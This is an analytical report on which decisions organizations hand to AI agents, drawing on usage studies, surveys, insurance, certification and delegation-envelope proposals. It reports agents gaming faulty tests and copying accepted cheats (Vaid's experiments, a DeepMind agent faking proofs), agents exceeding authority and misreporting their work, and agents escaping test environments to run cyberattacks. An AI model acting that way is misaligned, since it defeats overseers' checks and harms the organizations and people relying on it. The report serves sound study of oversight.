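Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed count. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, randomly sampled 998,481 "tool calls" from customers who build Claude into their own software. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file, looking up a record or sending a message. Anthropic used Claude to classify each call from its context by whether a person was involved, how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo the action.

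A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the calls, which leaves about 270,000 with no sign of a person. In 80 percent, the agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that someone must approve its actions. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8 percent, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer.

The real share with a person involved is probably lower than 73 percent. When Anthropic's staff checked some of the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it had found no one involved, but it sometimes counted a person when there was none. For example, an agent that screens customers' messages handles text from people who aren't directing it. Involvement is also a much weaker condition than sign-off.

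People were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Lenders do the opposite when they let software settle the clear cases and send the difficult ones to a loan officer. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

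Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most. Counting calls exaggerates coding's share of jobs, because a coding job takes more calls than other jobs do. For example, if each coding job took 100 calls and every other job took 10, an even split of calls would mean that only one job in 11 was a coding job.

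Looking at actions one at a time can also make irreversible harm seem rarer than it is. If 0.8 percent of actions were irreversible and they were spread evenly, the chance that a job with 50 actions included at least one would be

$$1 - 0.992^{50} \approx 0.33$$

Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, such as writing to customers, so fewer than a third of jobs would include one. Anthropic can't calculate the share because it can't reliably link separate calls from the same customer into one job.

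The study covers a single provider, and Anthropic sees only part of what its customers do. Someone may review an agent's work later in a system Anthropic can't access, or the agent may be working in a simulation. In one group of calls, agents traded cryptocurrency for profit with little human direction, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether any trades went through. Many of the riskiest actions looked like security tests. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, and the models have improved since then.

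### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic knows more about Claude Code, its own agent for programmers, because it can follow whole sessions. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can turn on automatic approval. New users used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used Claude Code for about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

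Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to people moving from checking every action in advance to watching for trouble. A new user who approves each step has little need to interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, concludes that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

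The comparison doesn't show that using the agent makes people trust it. People who distrust it may quit after a few sessions, which would make those who remain more trusting on average. The experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The data on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day.

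The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months, but the longest turns got longer. In early October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By January, that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, though it then fell somewhat. The increase was gradual, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model, so users' habits and the product's design probably mattered as well as the model's ability.

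Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR, a group that tests AI models, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But a programmer who expects half of such tasks to fail has good reason to keep watching. Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, by Claude's own assessment, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

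The agent also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and only 11 percent of stops were to request approval or confirmation. So users still make some of the larger choices, but the agent draws up the options, as with the procurement director's list of suppliers.

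Claude Code has since become part of many programmers' ordinary work. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

### Who accepts the code

A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits a "pull request", a proposed change that someone responsible for the program can accept or reject. In September 2026, GitHub, the largest site for this work, counted 110 million pull requests that began with an AI agent's draft. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), that was about six times the number in March, and agents' share of all pull requests rose from 17 percent to over 40 percent.

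These figures count proposed changes. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, describes a typical case in which a developer types a short instruction and the finished change arrives in a review queue minutes later. A person then decides whether to accept the agent's recommendation, unless the project accepts changes automatically. GitHub's total doesn't show how often changes are accepted automatically, or how carefully people read the ones they accept.

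It suggests that reviewers have far more to read. If agents drafted 17 percent of pull requests in March and a little over 40 percent in September, total pull requests rose from about 108 million to roughly 270 million. Reviewers would have had to do about two and a half times as much work in September as in March, or spend less time on each change.

Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarizes a study of more than 700 software firms in which agents greatly increased how much code developers wrote but not how much software the firms released. The bottleneck was human review. Software firms therefore have a reason to let some changes through without a reviewer, just as mortgage lenders had a reason to automate when they ran short of underwriters.

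A company can have AI write most of its new code without letting it decide which code to accept. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous fall. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that engineers still had to approve it.

Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but that by the laboratory's figures, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. An agent may have done the other 12 percent or so alone, though a person may still have approved the result. The underlying Google document, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), concludes that AI had not significantly accelerated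 the laboratory's research from end to end, and that people remained involved in the parts AI was starting to automate.

The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic a few weeks later in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu expects people to keep overseeing the process.

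Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the computing resources used to develop the next Gemini models. A research manager would normally decide which experiments get scarce computing time. But outsiders don't know how large the agents' share is or what limits apply to it, so they can't tell whether the agents are choosing research directions or just scheduling jobs that people have already approved. The October report gives numbers and is the better guide to what the laboratory had delegated by then.

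### What companies tell surveys

The results of two surveys from 2026 seem to conflict on how much freedom companies give agents. In the first, the technology site VentureBeat asked readers whether their organizations let agents change live software when automated tests are the only check. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in July, 75 percent of those using autonomous agents either allowed this or planned to within a year. In August, the share was 56 percent.

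Current practice is more cautious than either number suggests, because both include plans.

| Organizations using autonomous agents, August 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Already allow unreviewed changes by some low-risk agents or of some low-risk kinds | 32% |
| Are building toward it within 12 months | 24% |
| Expect to keep human review for the foreseeable future | 42% |

The share expecting to keep human review had been only 20 percent in July. Sampling chance is unlikely to explain a change this large, even though the August survey had only 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organizations that use such agents. The more serious problem is that each month's respondents were a separate group who had chosen to take part, and more of the August group made the final decisions on buying AI. VentureBeat compared only the final decision-makers in each month and still found a fall, from 88 to 61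 percent.

That comparison corrects for one difference between the groups, but they may differ in other ways. The share of respondents using OpenAI's tools for testing AI systems rose from 31 to 59 percent over the same month. Companies rarely adopt business software that fast, so the August respondents may have worked at different kinds of companies. The survey is decent evidence that many organizations still want a person to approve changes, but weak evidence that they became more cautious over the summer.

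Organizations have reason to be cautious. Of those that test their AI before release, 61 percent said that at least once in the past year, an agent or AI feature passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed.

For the second survey, PYMNTS, a trade publication about payments, questioned 60 senior technology executives in May, all at American companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that every wholesaler, 90 percent of retailers and 85 percent of construction firms limited agents to looking up information. The other 15 percent of construction firms gave agents no access. No company gave agents full permission to act on their own.

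The percentages make the sample look larger than it is. If the 60 executives were divided equally among the three industries, the 5 percent of retailers that let agents act with human approval would be one company out of 20.

The two surveys are compatible because they asked different people different questions. VentureBeat's readers work with software, and an organization counts as allowing unreviewed changes if it permits them for even one low-risk agent. PYMNTS asked companies that move and sell goods about "fully" autonomous action, which is a much stricter standard.

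A company that bars AI agents from acting may still let software make some of its decisions. A wholesaler that only lets its agents look up information may have let an ordinary reorder program buy stock for decades. The wholesalers in the survey used AI in 35 of the 75 tasks that PYMNTS tracked. One of the most common uses was generating contracts and proposals, which 75 percent of the wholesalers did. A manager who signs such a contract after a quick look has formal authority over it, but the software may have set most of the terms.

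### Insurance claims and supplier negotiations

Outside software, companies tend to give an agent one part of a decision and surround it with fixed rules. Mills (2026) reports an example in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* from Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells decision software to banks and insurers. An agent extracts the facts from a claim's documents and compares them with the customer's coverage, and then the insurer's existing rules apply. Routine claims go through automatically, and a person handles the unusual ones.

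The rules may be the same as before, but the agent now supplies the facts they are applied to. Suppose a policy covers burst pipes but not floods. If the agent misreads a plumber's report and records a burst pipe as a flood, the insurer will follow its rule and refuse a claim it should have paid. Dutch officials similarly kept some control over automated decisions by choosing how to enter the facts.

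Wehmeyer says that companies often start an agent on a narrow group of simple cases and give it more as it proves accurate. He warns that they may then pay too much attention to the share of cases handled without a person. In his invented example, an insurer with 10,000 claims raises that share from 60 to 80 percent, which saves 2,000 reviews at $30 each, or $60,000. If the agent causes the insurer to overpay 3 percent of those 2,000 claims by $2,000 each, the errors cost $120,000, leaving the insurer $60,000 worse off.

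This is a supplier's description of good practice, and it includes no results from a named insurer. One of the better documented cases with results is older and involves simpler software. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers and too few buyers to negotiate with all of them, so many of the smaller suppliers had standard terms that nobody had discussed. In 2021 its Canadian business tried a negotiating chatbot from the company Pactum on 89 suppliers of things its stores use but don't resell, such as shopping carts.

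Walmart's staff decided in advance which terms its chatbot could trade when negotiating with suppliers. In *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues report that the chatbot reached agreement with 64 percent of the suppliers, against a target of 20 percent, and saved an average of 1.5 percent on the spending it negotiated. That is $750 on a $50,000 contract, which might not cover the cost of a buyer's time.

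The chatbot mostly took on decisions that people had not been making, much as credit scoring made very small loans worthwhile. This lowers the standard it has to meet, since the alternative was no negotiation. Walmart also measured only the savings on completed deals and did not compare them with what a skilled buyer would have obtained from the same suppliers.

### A shop run by an agent

Anthropic gave an agent a more open-ended job in its San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a version of Claude ran a small shop there for about a month. The agent chose what to sell, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people from the company Andon Labs restocked the shelves. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment, so mistakes could not cost much.

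The agent lost money. It turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for $15, sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and let employees talk it into discounts. Each decision was small and easy to check, but the agent also had to balance pleasing customers against making a profit, and did so badly.

In a second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools for tracking stock and costs. It also made the agent check prices and delivery times before giving customers a quote. The weeks with losses largely disappeared. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to these procedures, so the job became easier to delegate partly because it became more structured.

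Anthropic also had a second agent manage the shopkeeper, with less success. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. When the shopkeeper asked to treat a customer leniently, the manager agreed about eight times as often as it refused. The manager used the same underlying model, so it tended to be overly accommodating too, just as Michigan's fraud investigators had relied on the same misleading wage averages as the software. A fixed limit on the value of refunds, like the $25 cap in ServiceNow's demonstration, would have stopped the largest giveaways without relying on the manager's judgment.

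These experiments took place in a friendly office, where some customers enjoyed trying to trick the shopkeeper. The models are now out of date, and current ones would probably do better.

### What agents still do less well

Standard tests are a poor guide to which decisions an organization can hand to AI agents, though newer models have been improving quickly on them. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

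The models did best on well-defined tasks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the kind of work Simon called nonprogrammed, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings.

The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. If this is true generally, a company can't rely on an agent to notice when an employee's plan is better than its own. But Epoch's tasks come from one small organization with high standards, and many companies would accept work 82 percent as good if it cost much less.

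In a separate Epoch test of whether agents could come up with a new idea, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to improve how an AI model is trained. They compared the results with a technique that researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. With thousands of dollars of computing time, the agents' best attempt achieved 15 percent of the improvement that the researchers' technique did. These early results cover only one technique, but they suggest that people still had to supply the most valuable ideas, even in a field where agents write most of the code.

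Agents can also finish a task in a way that the person who assigned it would not have accepted. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and used an AI model to find those that described such a failure. In the 4,367 posts it identified, they counted failures in 23 categories, including agents exceeding their authority, misreporting what they had done, and using up time and money without making progress.

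Mittal and colleagues argue that some of this is unavoidable when people delegate through short instructions. Someone who tells an agent to fix some code hasn't said which files it may change, how much it may spend or when it should stop and ask. The agent has to decide these things itself, so it has discretion that nobody deliberately gave it. The designers of the Dutch student-grant program filled such gaps once, in advance, but an agent may fill the same gap differently each time.

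The posts can't show how common the failures are, because people are more likely to write about a dramatic failure than a dull one. So the researchers also described failures to 73 experienced users and asked whether they had experienced them, and how serious and noticeable they were. An agent running without making progress was among the most commonly experienced failures, and an agent exposing sensitive information was the least common.

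The users considered the most serious failures the hardest to notice. These are opinions from a small group, who couldn't report failures they never discovered. But if the users are right, the interruptions Anthropic counted in Claude Code mostly reflect milder problems. A programmer soon sees that an agent is stuck, but may not find out for months that it copied a customer's password into a public file.

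## What the record predicts for open-ended decisions

AI agents are too new for their history to show which decisions organizations will hand them next, but older software provides more evidence. The table rates eight earlier cases based on conditions when software took over the decision.

| Decision | Volume | Auditability | Who bore the loss from errors | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | High | High: anyone could redo the sum | Employer or employee | High |
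| Tax assessment | High | High: fixed rules, stored figures | Taxpayer or state | High |
| Consumer credit | High | Medium: defaults visible, wrong refusals not | Lender for defaults, applicant for wrong refusals | Medium |
| Card fraud | High | Medium: fast results, no reasons | Mostly the bank | Medium |
| Stock trading | High | High: every order left a record | Trading firm | Low |
| Mortgages | High | Medium: secret formula, tested on old loans | Buyer of the loan, and the borrower | Low |
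| Benefit debts | High | Low: a rerun repeated the false assumption | Recipient | Medium: refunds came years late |
| House buying | Medium | Medium: resale prices, months later | Zillow | Low |

The ratings are rough and were made with hindsight. Volume was high in almost every case, and in seven of the eight somebody had a reasonable way to check the results.

Fewer of the decisions were easy to undo. Stock trades, mortgages and house purchases are all hard to reverse, but in each case an organization that relied on the software risked its own money and could measure its losses. The agencies that raised false benefit debts had weak checks, and other people paid for the mistakes. Organizations may accept irreversible decisions when they can measure and afford the losses, and weak checks when the losses fall on someone else, but eight cases are too few to establish this.

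Legal protections and technical limits mostly came after software was already making the decisions. The American law that made lenders give reasons dates from 1974, sixteen years after the first commercial scorecards. The rule requiring brokers to block erroneous orders dates from 2010, when trading by software was already routine. The law tended to change first only where it had required a person to decide, as with Dutch traffic fines.

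A table of chosen cases can't prove why organizations delegated decisions to software. This one leaves out high-volume decisions that stayed with people, such as most police decisions. If there were 100 kinds of high-volume decision, the table could look the same whether organizations had delegated 8 of them or 80. A better test would start with a list of decisions that organizations were considering delegating, then record which ones they delegated and when.

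### Predictions that could fail

If the same conditions matter for AI agents, companies will probably let agents issue refunds and buy supplies under a cap before they let them hire people, dismiss them or choose a strategy. Refunds are frequent enough for a company to measure the agent's error rate. A company that dismisses 40 people a year has few cases to measure, and one wrong dismissal may lead to a lawsuit. The prediction would be wrong if surveys found that more large employers let agents dismiss staff without approval than let them make small purchases.

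In hiring, software will probably take over rejecting applicants well before it decides who gets an offer, because rejections are high-volume decisions whose errors mostly harm people who never learn of them. The lawsuit against Workday is partly about whether software is already making these rejections.

A second prediction is that agents will prepare a given type of decision before they can commit the organization to it. Most wholesalers in the PYMNTS survey already used AI to generate contracts and proposals, but none let agents act on their own. The prediction would be wrong if companies regularly let agents sign types of contracts that agents had never drafted for them. Decisions that nobody was making before may be an exception, because there is no existing process for the agent to assist. For example, Walmart's chatbot made agreements with small suppliers from the start, though within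 terms Walmart's staff had set.

Insurers will probably also set terms before companies give software wider authority, at least when a company can't absorb a large loss. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. According to Snape (2026), in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, the insurance broker Lockton has warned that insurers may assess and price autonomous transactions differently.

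Others in the industry resist AI exclusions. John Doyle, who heads the broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Cyber insurers have mostly clarified how their existing wording applies to AI (Claims Journal, 2026, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*).

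This prediction has little historical support. What support there is comes from the eye-screening device and Utah's prescription trial, not from the eight cases in the table. The prediction would be wrong if smaller companies commonly let agents commit large sums while their insurance policies excluded the agents' mistakes.

### Three rival views

Some people expect capability alone to matter, so that organizations delegate a task as soon as software can do it well enough. The best evidence for this view comes from programming, where Anthropic's staff stepped in less often as Claude Code got better at their hardest tasks, though neither the law nor insurance had changed.

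Equally capable software can have very different amounts of authority. Software handles most tax returns in the Netherlands but only a small share in Baden-Württemberg, although German computers do the arithmetic just as well. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give the example of a legal assistant that drafts a correct clause but has no authority to send it. They expect that when a task lacks clear authority or acceptable evidence, supplying what is missing will help more than giving the model longer to think. Nobody has yet tested this. Greater capability also doesn't determine who bears the losses from the errors that remain.

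Another view is that competition overrides caution. The refinancing boom in mortgages and the race for speed in stock trading pushed firms toward software. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), warns that agents competing on price and speed may have an incentive to skip expensive safety checks.

Whether that happens depends on who bears the loss. Suppose a check costs $0.50 per transaction and prevents a $2,000 error once in every 1,000 transactions, avoiding an average loss of $2 per transaction. A company that bears the whole loss gains $1.50 per transaction by checking. A company that bears only a tenth saves $0.20 by spending $0.50, so a rival that skips the check can charge $0.30 less. Competition should therefore reduce caution most where customers or strangers bear the losses. Tomašev and his co-authors propose "safety floors"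 for this reason, meaning checks that nobody may skip for certain kinds of task, such as financial transactions.

The most serious challenge to these predictions is that agents may not fit the pattern. Lyons gave its computer a defined decision, calculating wages. A company that connects an agent to its e-mail gives it access to a system, which the agent could use to answer a complaint, accept a price or reveal a secret. Nobody has listed these decisions, so nobody has rated them for how often they arise or whether they can be reversed.

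Claims Journal describes how this troubles insurers. Most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, such as a break-in. But an agent that a company lets into its network to fix security flaws might exploit one and expose confidential data. That loss would involve no conventional hacker, and perhaps no unauthorized access at the outset. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks on companies without direct human instruction, though no one reported damage.

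Organizations can, however, divide access into defined decisions. A company can let an agent read every e-mail but send only certain kinds of reply. Some companies will probably set such limits, and the old conditions should matter again for them. The predictions above hold only for these companies. Others will probably grant broad access because it is convenient, and their agents will make decisions that nobody chose to delegate.

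### Tying authority to the task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a way to set those limits without writing a rule for every case. It describes a task by eleven characteristics, including how much depends on it, how hard the result is to verify and whether anyone can reverse the effects. These characteristics determine how much authority the agent receives.

An agent can have standing permission for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, it gets permission only for a specific task and only until that task ends, with a person's approval where appropriate. Agents with a poor or short track record face caps on the value of their transactions. Software may automatically reassign a reversible task that fails, but failure in an irreversible and critical task should stop the work or bring in a person.

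An agent may also pass part of its work to another agent, which may pass it on again. Under the proposal, each agent hands over only the permissions the smaller task needs. At certain points, called liability firebreaks, an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. Since a program can't be sued, a company would have to accept that liability for it.

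Tomašev and colleagues propose that, before delegating a task that is hard to verify, the delegator should keep dividing it until someone can check each part. This works well for software, where each part can have its own tests. It works less well for a decision such as whether to enter a new market. An analyst can verify the size of the market and the cost of a factory, but someone still has to weigh them against each other. The proposal also relies on agents' reputations, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could build a good one by accepting only easy tasks. They report no trial of the whole system.

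Authority need not be all or nothing. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats it as a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$u = \alpha\,u_{AI} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{ref}$$

Here $u_{AI}$ is the AI's recommendation and $u_{ref}$ comes from a process the organization has already validated. If the AI recommends ordering 1,000 boxes, the usual reorder formula gives 600, and $\alpha$ is 0.25, the company orders 700. The weight $\alpha$ rises or falls as evidence about the AI accumulates. In Dixon's simulations, this adaptive policy did better than five simpler ones, except where the AI stayed poor. In that case, falling back quickly on the validated process worked best. The method suits quantities, but not choices such as which builder to hire, because the options can't be averaged.

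### An envelope for a purchasing agent

A delegation envelope is a set of actions that an organization approves in advance. In the version that Armesto and Kolb define, an action $a$ is inside the envelope $D$ if it meets four conditions:

$$D = \{a : \sigma(a) \land \epsilon(a) \land \pi(a) \land \iota(a)\}$$

The action must belong to the right task ($\sigma$), rest on acceptable information ($\epsilon$), follow a permitted method ($\pi$) and fall within the agent's authority ($\iota$). The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and passes the matter to a person or does nothing outside the envelope. In the paper's example, an agent that rebooks business travel may act alone on domestic trips in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200.

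An invented company might write the following envelope for an agent that buys warehouse supplies.

| Condition | Rule |
|---|---|
| Right task | Items on the supply list, up to four weeks' use |
| Acceptable information | Stock counts less than a day old, prices from the supplier's current catalog |
| Permitted method | Three quotes for any order above $500, and a right to cancel within 48 hours |
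| Authority | Approved suppliers, at most $2,000 per order and $10,000 per week |

The agent can place a $1,500 order for boxes by itself. The company treats orders between $2,000 and $2,500 as borderline, so the agent asks the purchasing manager about those. If a supplier e-mails new bank details, the request is outside the agent's authority, and the agent passes it on without paying.

The four conditions do not stop the agent from buying $6,000 of shelving in four orders of $1,500. Each order is allowed, and the total is below the weekly cap. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a condition on the whole sequence of actions. In their example, a company lets someone draft payments and approve payments, but not approve one they drafted. For the shelving, the company could count all orders for the same purpose within 30 days as one, which would put the purchase outside the envelope.

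Some conditions call for judgment, so the agent may be unsure whether an action meets them. An organization can require more confidence for more serious actions. If the agent estimates a 98 percent chance that each of the four conditions is met, and the estimates are independent, the chance that all four are met is about 92 percent. That might be enough for goods the company can return but not for a custom order. However, AI models tend to be overconfident, so a program outside the model should enforce anything it can check exactly, such as the caps.

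The caps also let an organization calculate the most the agent can waste, which is $10,000 between reviews if someone reviews the purchases every week. That figure doesn't include harm other than wasted money, such as the agent telling a supplier what its competitors charge.

Writing an envelope is like turning judgment into rules, but the writers have less to specify. Payroll rules determine the exact wage, while this envelope lets the agent choose among approved suppliers. An organization can therefore delegate a decision without knowing how to program it, as long as it can say which outcomes it would accept, though few companies could do that for a new strategy. Armesto and Kolb present no new data, and they are executives at a software company that develops related systems. They note that a harmful policy can still authorize a harmful action.

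### Certifying agents

A company that buys an agent may not be able to test whether the agent respects such limits. AIUC-1, a certification launched in 2025 by the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), provides outside evidence. Its more than 50 requirements cover risks such as unauthorized actions and prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that an agent reads.

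AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate, while an outside firm collects evidence about the vendor's controls. One of these firms, Schellman, says AIUC tests agents with thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents and repeats the testing every quarter. BSI, an established standards body, also audits vendors' controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

AIUC also sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. Its founder, Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk, and that insurers can often require certain steps before certification. If this model spreads, it would support the prediction that insurers will set terms before organizations give software wider authority.

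In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out several weaknesses in the standard. It doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit, including which tools and data the test covers. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, whose ratings of the companies that paid them contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost them money. This argument is stronger if AIUC's own policies cover more of the losses.

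Certification could also determine where an agent may work. Payroll software ran on the employer's machine, but an agent that shops for someone may act inside that person's account at an online store, and the store may want to block it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) compares three rules for deciding whether the agent gets access. If the store decides, it can protect its systems, but users and developers have less reason to invest in agents the store could shut out. If the user decides, the agent's developer may spend too little on preventing harm to others. Under the third rule, the store must admit agents that meet a safety standard and may refuse the rest. In the paper's illustrative simulations, this third rule wastes less value than the other two, though the result depends on the assumptions used.

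### When agents copy each other's mistakes

An agent that behaves well when tested alone may behave differently among other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

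Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, labeled to show whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

These numbers change the risk for a whole team. Suppose four agents work one after another. If each cheats independently 7 percent of the time, the chance that all four cheat is

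$$0.07^4 \approx 0.000024$$

or about 1 in 42,000. If each later agent instead sees an accepted cheat and copies it 94 percent of the time, the chance is

$$0.07 \times 0.94^3 \approx 0.058$$

or nearly 6 percent. The error then resembles a repeated error in ordinary software, even though no line of code is at fault.

Rejecting cheats did not stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because an "accepted" label may work as permission, and because the record shows a method that passes when every honest attempt has failed. A company that only corrects the label would leave that method in the record for agents to see.

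Vaid also put one cheating agent into each of several networks of 256, where every agent saw the unlabeled work of six neighbors. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12 percent. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem, so the cheating did not always last.

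All the tasks were programming problems, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and most of the agents used the same OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so the choice of model matters a great deal. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a less artificial case, in which one of 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs found a way to make an unproven statement trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents that copy misconduct in such cases may already have been inclined to it. It is therefore unclear how strongly misconduct spreads outside experiments.

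Agents can also fail together without seeing each other's work, because many companies rely on the same few models. Claims Journal reports that some insurers are discussing whether to exclude losses that one model causes at many companies at once. A company can't remove this risk by itself, but it can limit copying among its own agents. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and giving honest agents a way to warn the team before the work is accepted. A company with 50 purchasing agents could have someone check any new way of placing orders before it enters their shared record, and apply the $10,000 weekly cap to all 50 combined.
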